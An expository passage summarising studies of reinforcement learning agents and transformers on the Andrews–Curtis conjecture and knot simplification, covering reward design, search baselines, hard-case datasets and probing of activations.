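Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Math Problems Hard for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the Andrews–Curtis conjecture from 1965. It concerns pairs of words written with x, y and their inverses, where a letter next to its own inverse cancels. Each move inverts a word, joins one word to the end of the other, or puts a letter in front of a word and that letter's inverse at the end. The goal is to reach the pair (x, y). From (xy, y), one can invert the second word to get y⁻¹, join it to the first to get xyy⁻¹ = x, and invert the second word back to y. The conjecture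 is that these moves can always reach (x, y) from a pair that describes the trivial group, which has only one element.

The agent received a penalty at each step for the total length of the words, capped at 10, and a reward of 1,000 for finishing. The obvious shortcut is to keep shortening the words, which fails on cases where they first have to grow. An agent limited to 200 moves solved 431 of 1,190 standard cases. A simple search that always continues from the shortest pair of words found so far solved all of those and about a hundred more.

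When the researchers gradually raised the limit to 1,200 moves, the agent solved two cases that the search had missed. In one of them, the total length of the words rose from 17 to 29 before it fell, so the agent had learned to do more than shorten the words at every step.

Shehper and colleagues also counted how often the agents used each move. In the longest solutions, the most common were the four that put a letter in front of the second word and that letter's inverse behind it. Two runs solved the same case in 62 and 200 moves, but used each kind of move in similar proportions. This may reflect a learned strategy or the problem itself, if any solution needs many such moves.

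In *The Two-Hump Problem*, Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues (2026) found a reason why such agents have trouble learning anything beyond the shortcut. They improved the simple search by letting it make many small moves at once. It then solved 604 of the 1,190 cases after examining at most 10,000 pairs of words. Raising the limit to 1 million pairs solved only 36 more cases, and raising it to 10 million solved no others. So almost every case is either easy or out of reach, and few are both solvable and hard enough that an agent that always shortens would fail. CoinRun had the same gap, because every training level put the coin at the end.

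Fagan and colleagues used substitutions to help build a set of more than 1.1 million hard but solvable pairs of words. For example, replacing x with xy throughout a solvable pair gives another solvable pair. Short solutions to the new pair often require the words to become much longer, so a search that favours short words struggles. With all their improvements, the team solved over 100 standard cases whose status had been unknown.

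*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) describes an agent that tries to simplify a tangled loop into a plain ring. The agent rewrites a string of symbols representing the loop's crossings, aiming to empty it. It relied more on braid relations, which rearrange crossings, than on one of the moves that change the number of strands. Separate transformers only classified loops as knotted or not. Their confidence tracked the degree of the Jones polynomial, which mathematicians use to tell knots apart, although the transformers had not been given it. But confidence is an output, and the degree may rise with simpler features such as the number of crossings. A better test would probe the transformers for the polynomial and compare the result with how well those simpler features alone predict it.

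Shehper and colleagues examined activations in a transformer, though not in their agent. They trained the transformer to predict the next letter in 1.8 million pairs of words, without labels for which were hard. In a map of its activations for the standard cases, the cases that the simple search had solved tended to cluster apart from those it had not, much more than in an untrained network. The clusters suggest that the transformer had learned something related to difficulty, but the length of the words could also explain them. Length alone predicted which cases one of their agents could solve, with an F1 score of 0.885, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The best combination of features, which described the pairs reachable within five moves, raised the score to 0.962. A probe on the agent's own activations would have to beat the score from length to show that the agent represents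 anything deeper about the problem.
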